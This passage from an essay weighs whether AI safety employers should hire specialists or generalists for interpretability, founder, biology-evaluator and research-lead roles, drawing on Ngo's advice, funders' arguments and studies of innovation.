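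Funders make a different argument, about the field as a whole. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs a grant programme, the Alignment Project, because it thinks progress will need contributions from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory. Its page for applicants, *The Alignment Project*, invites researchers from fields that "may have never considered this topic before". OpenAI, which has given the programme $7.5 million, says alignment research needs to "scale diversity" as AI systems become more capable.

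This is a good reason to fund many disciplines, but each grant can go to a specialist. UK AISI has organised its research priorities by discipline, and says it chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. A complexity theorist who has never worked on anything else could be an ideal grantee. For an employer with one post, the funders' argument supports hiring someone from a discipline the team lacks, whether or not that person has also worked in other fields.

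### The case for a narrow researcher

Ngo's main advice to people entering governance research is to pick one relevant topic and become an expert on it. The post lists about two dozen topics that had no world expert on how they apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They include tracking specialised chips, inspecting models on site and preventing the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Ngo expects people to branch out later and eventually do "strategy research" with wider implications, but thinks starting there is a bad plan because strategy research goes much better when it builds on detailed expertise.

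This advice fits the pivot penalty and the finding that specialists in mathematics gained on generalists where change was fast. Moving into AI safety can be hard for experienced people too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy, who described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. The group is small and includes only people who attempted the move.

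But Ngo thinks expertise in AI safety takes less than ten years. In the same post, Ngo suggests that a newcomer could extend what the field knows about one of these governance topics within six months. On technical work, Ngo says physicists and mathematicians often overestimate how much theory they need, because deep learning is a much shallower field than theirs. First-year university mathematics is enough to start, and coding skill matters more.

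If this is right, a capable outsider may need less time to catch up than a specialist's long record suggests. Many of Ngo's topics also require knowledge of two subjects, such as computer hardware and arms control, so the advice is mainly about the order in which to learn things. It favors a candidate who has studied at least one field in depth over one who has only dipped into several, but both a specialist and an experienced generalist could have that depth.

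My reading of this evidence would be misleading as a general rule for either type, because the four posts below ask for different things.

### An interpretability researcher in a mature programme

Someone who joins an established interpretability team has to understand many recent results and build on them quickly. The mathematics study by Teodoridis and colleagues is the most relevant evidence, and it favours a specialist. The evidence is moderately strong for mathematicians but weaker for this role, because even the generalists in the study had worked only within theoretical mathematics. It can't show whether someone who has worked only on interpretability would do better than someone who has worked across machine learning.

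The pivot penalty is another reason to prefer someone who already knows the methods. But teams such as Anthropic's have changed their goals within a few years, so the employer needs someone with deep knowledge of methods that will still be useful after the current project. A candidate who knows how to test claims about a network's internal activity can apply that skill to a new goal, while someone who has mastered only one tool may have to start again.

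Ngo recommends that newcomers learn by replicating papers and then trying to extend them, and the same exercise would make a good work test. The employer could give candidates a recent result, ask them to reproduce part of it, and check whether they notice where the original evidence is weak. The employer could also ask candidates about a time when their method stopped working and what they did next. If two candidates do equally well, the employer can choose the one with more breadth.

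### A founder of a new research direction

Recombination theory and Wentworth's argument both seem to favour a founder with a broad background. Papers that cited new combinations of journals had more extreme successes, and teams of generalists wrote more papers with high disruption scores. But the nanotube patents that opened new topics drew on more closely related and less varied sources, and Turing's example suggests that important ideas can come from within one field. The evidence for this role is weak and conflicting, so breadth alone should count for little in the hiring decision.

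The skills a founder needs depend on the research direction. Ngo says that alignment theory, the search for formal ways to reason about advanced AI, seems to require exceptional mathematical skill, a deep understanding of machine-learning theory and good philosophical judgement, so a founder in this area would need both breadth and depth. Ngo also warns that success is even rarer there than in other alignment research, so most founders with these skills will still fail.

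A founder's publication list is a poor guide, since novel work can take years to attract citations. Ngo advises looking for the core intuition about why a direction should succeed, because mathematics or a complicated algorithm can hide the lack of one. An employer could ask the candidate to explain that intuition without the mathematics or the algorithm, name the first experiment or theorem that would test it, and say what result would make them give up. The employer could also ask why the candidate abandoned earlier ideas, since the reasons may be more revealing than the ideas that worked.

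Independence matters too, and a four-week trial won't measure it well. The employer should look for at least one project that the candidate chose and completed without a supervisor, and ask a collaborator which important decisions the candidate made.

### An evaluator who needs outside expertise

A team testing whether a model gives dangerous help with biology needs someone who knows which steps in a laboratory procedure are difficult and which answers sound convincing but would fail. A machine-learning researcher who has read some biology may miss both. The case for hiring a specialist here is strong, but it rests more on the nature of the task than on any study of citations.

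The pivot penalty is less worrying for a biologist who joins the team to judge biological answers, because they are using familiar knowledge for a new audience, much like the outsiders in Shi and Evans's study. The danger is greater if the employer also expects the biologist to write the software and analyse the results. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* gives some support for dividing the work, since outside specialists took part in motion-sensing research by working with generalists. That study concerned a sensor rather than a safety test, so it is only suggestive.

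"Biology" is too broad a requirement, because an ecologist and a virologist may be unable to judge each other's procedures. The employer should identify the techniques that the test will cover and look for hands-on experience of them. Ngo argues that the best evaluations would be simple enough for people with no background in alignment to run. Candidates could therefore write a harmless test question and a marking guide, and a non-biologist would use the guide to grade several answers. A second biologist could then check the grades.

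The post can't require a reference from someone in AI safety, because the best candidates may never have met anyone in the field. A short work trial would suit them better. If the team needs a particular technique for only a few weeks, it may be better to hire a specialist consultant and keep the permanent post for someone who can run tests in several subjects.

### A research lead who joins several lines of work

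The evidence for breadth is strongest for a hire who has to connect other people's work. Melero and Palomeras suspected, but did not measure, that broad inventors help mainly by making teams work together better. The Kinect research and the study of firms that hired outside inventors also suggest that generalists help colleagues use unfamiliar knowledge. I consider this support moderate because several studies agree, but all come from other industries.

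The lead doesn't have to be the team's best researcher. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that research managers are particularly hard to find and that a good one need not be a great researcher. Kidd, in an interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, described amplifiers, who support other people's research, as the field's "low hanging fruit" for training programmes. Employers should be careful about advertising for a "generalist", because in AI safety the word often refers to staff who run operations or build up the field, many of whom have never done research.

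The employer could test for this kind of breadth by giving candidates short drafts from two of the team's projects and asking where the results of one should change the plans of the other. People who worked under a candidate can say whether the candidate made such connections in practice. The most useful referees are specialists from different fields, because each can say whether the candidate understood their work well enough to notice a mistake. If only the referees from one field trust the candidate, he or she may be a specialist in that field who is interested in the others.

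### The first hire and the tenth

A founder making a first hire has no other staff to fill the gaps, so the new person must be able to do the central work of the first project. Mistakes are also more serious, because there may be nobody senior with time to correct them. In a reply to a reader of its report, MATS said that most organisations have one founder with a new agenda, while everyone else carries it out. That fits the demand for iterators MATS found among the smallest technical organisations.

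If the founder supplies the ideas and the connections between fields, the first hire should usually have deep knowledge of the method the project depends on. If the founder already has that knowledge, a broader first hire may be better, provided the project will use the extra skills in its first year. These recommendations are inferences, because no study compared first hires.

By the tenth hire, the team can include different kinds of people, and the employer can judge a candidate by what the other nine lack. One way to find out is to list the questions that delayed the team's work over the past year. If nobody could answer a question, the team needs a specialist in that subject. If someone on the team knew the answer but nobody thought to ask, a person who can connect the projects would help more.

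A larger team can also take more risk. Suppose each researcher who pursues an unusual idea has a 10% chance of a major success. A team with ten such researchers has a 65% chance of at least one success if their projects are independent. But if all ten projects rely on the same assumption about how future AI systems will work, they may succeed or fail together, and the team's chance of any success could be as low as 10%, the same as with one researcher. A team is therefore more likely to have a success with ten specialists whose projects rest on different assumptions than with ten generalists who share the same one.
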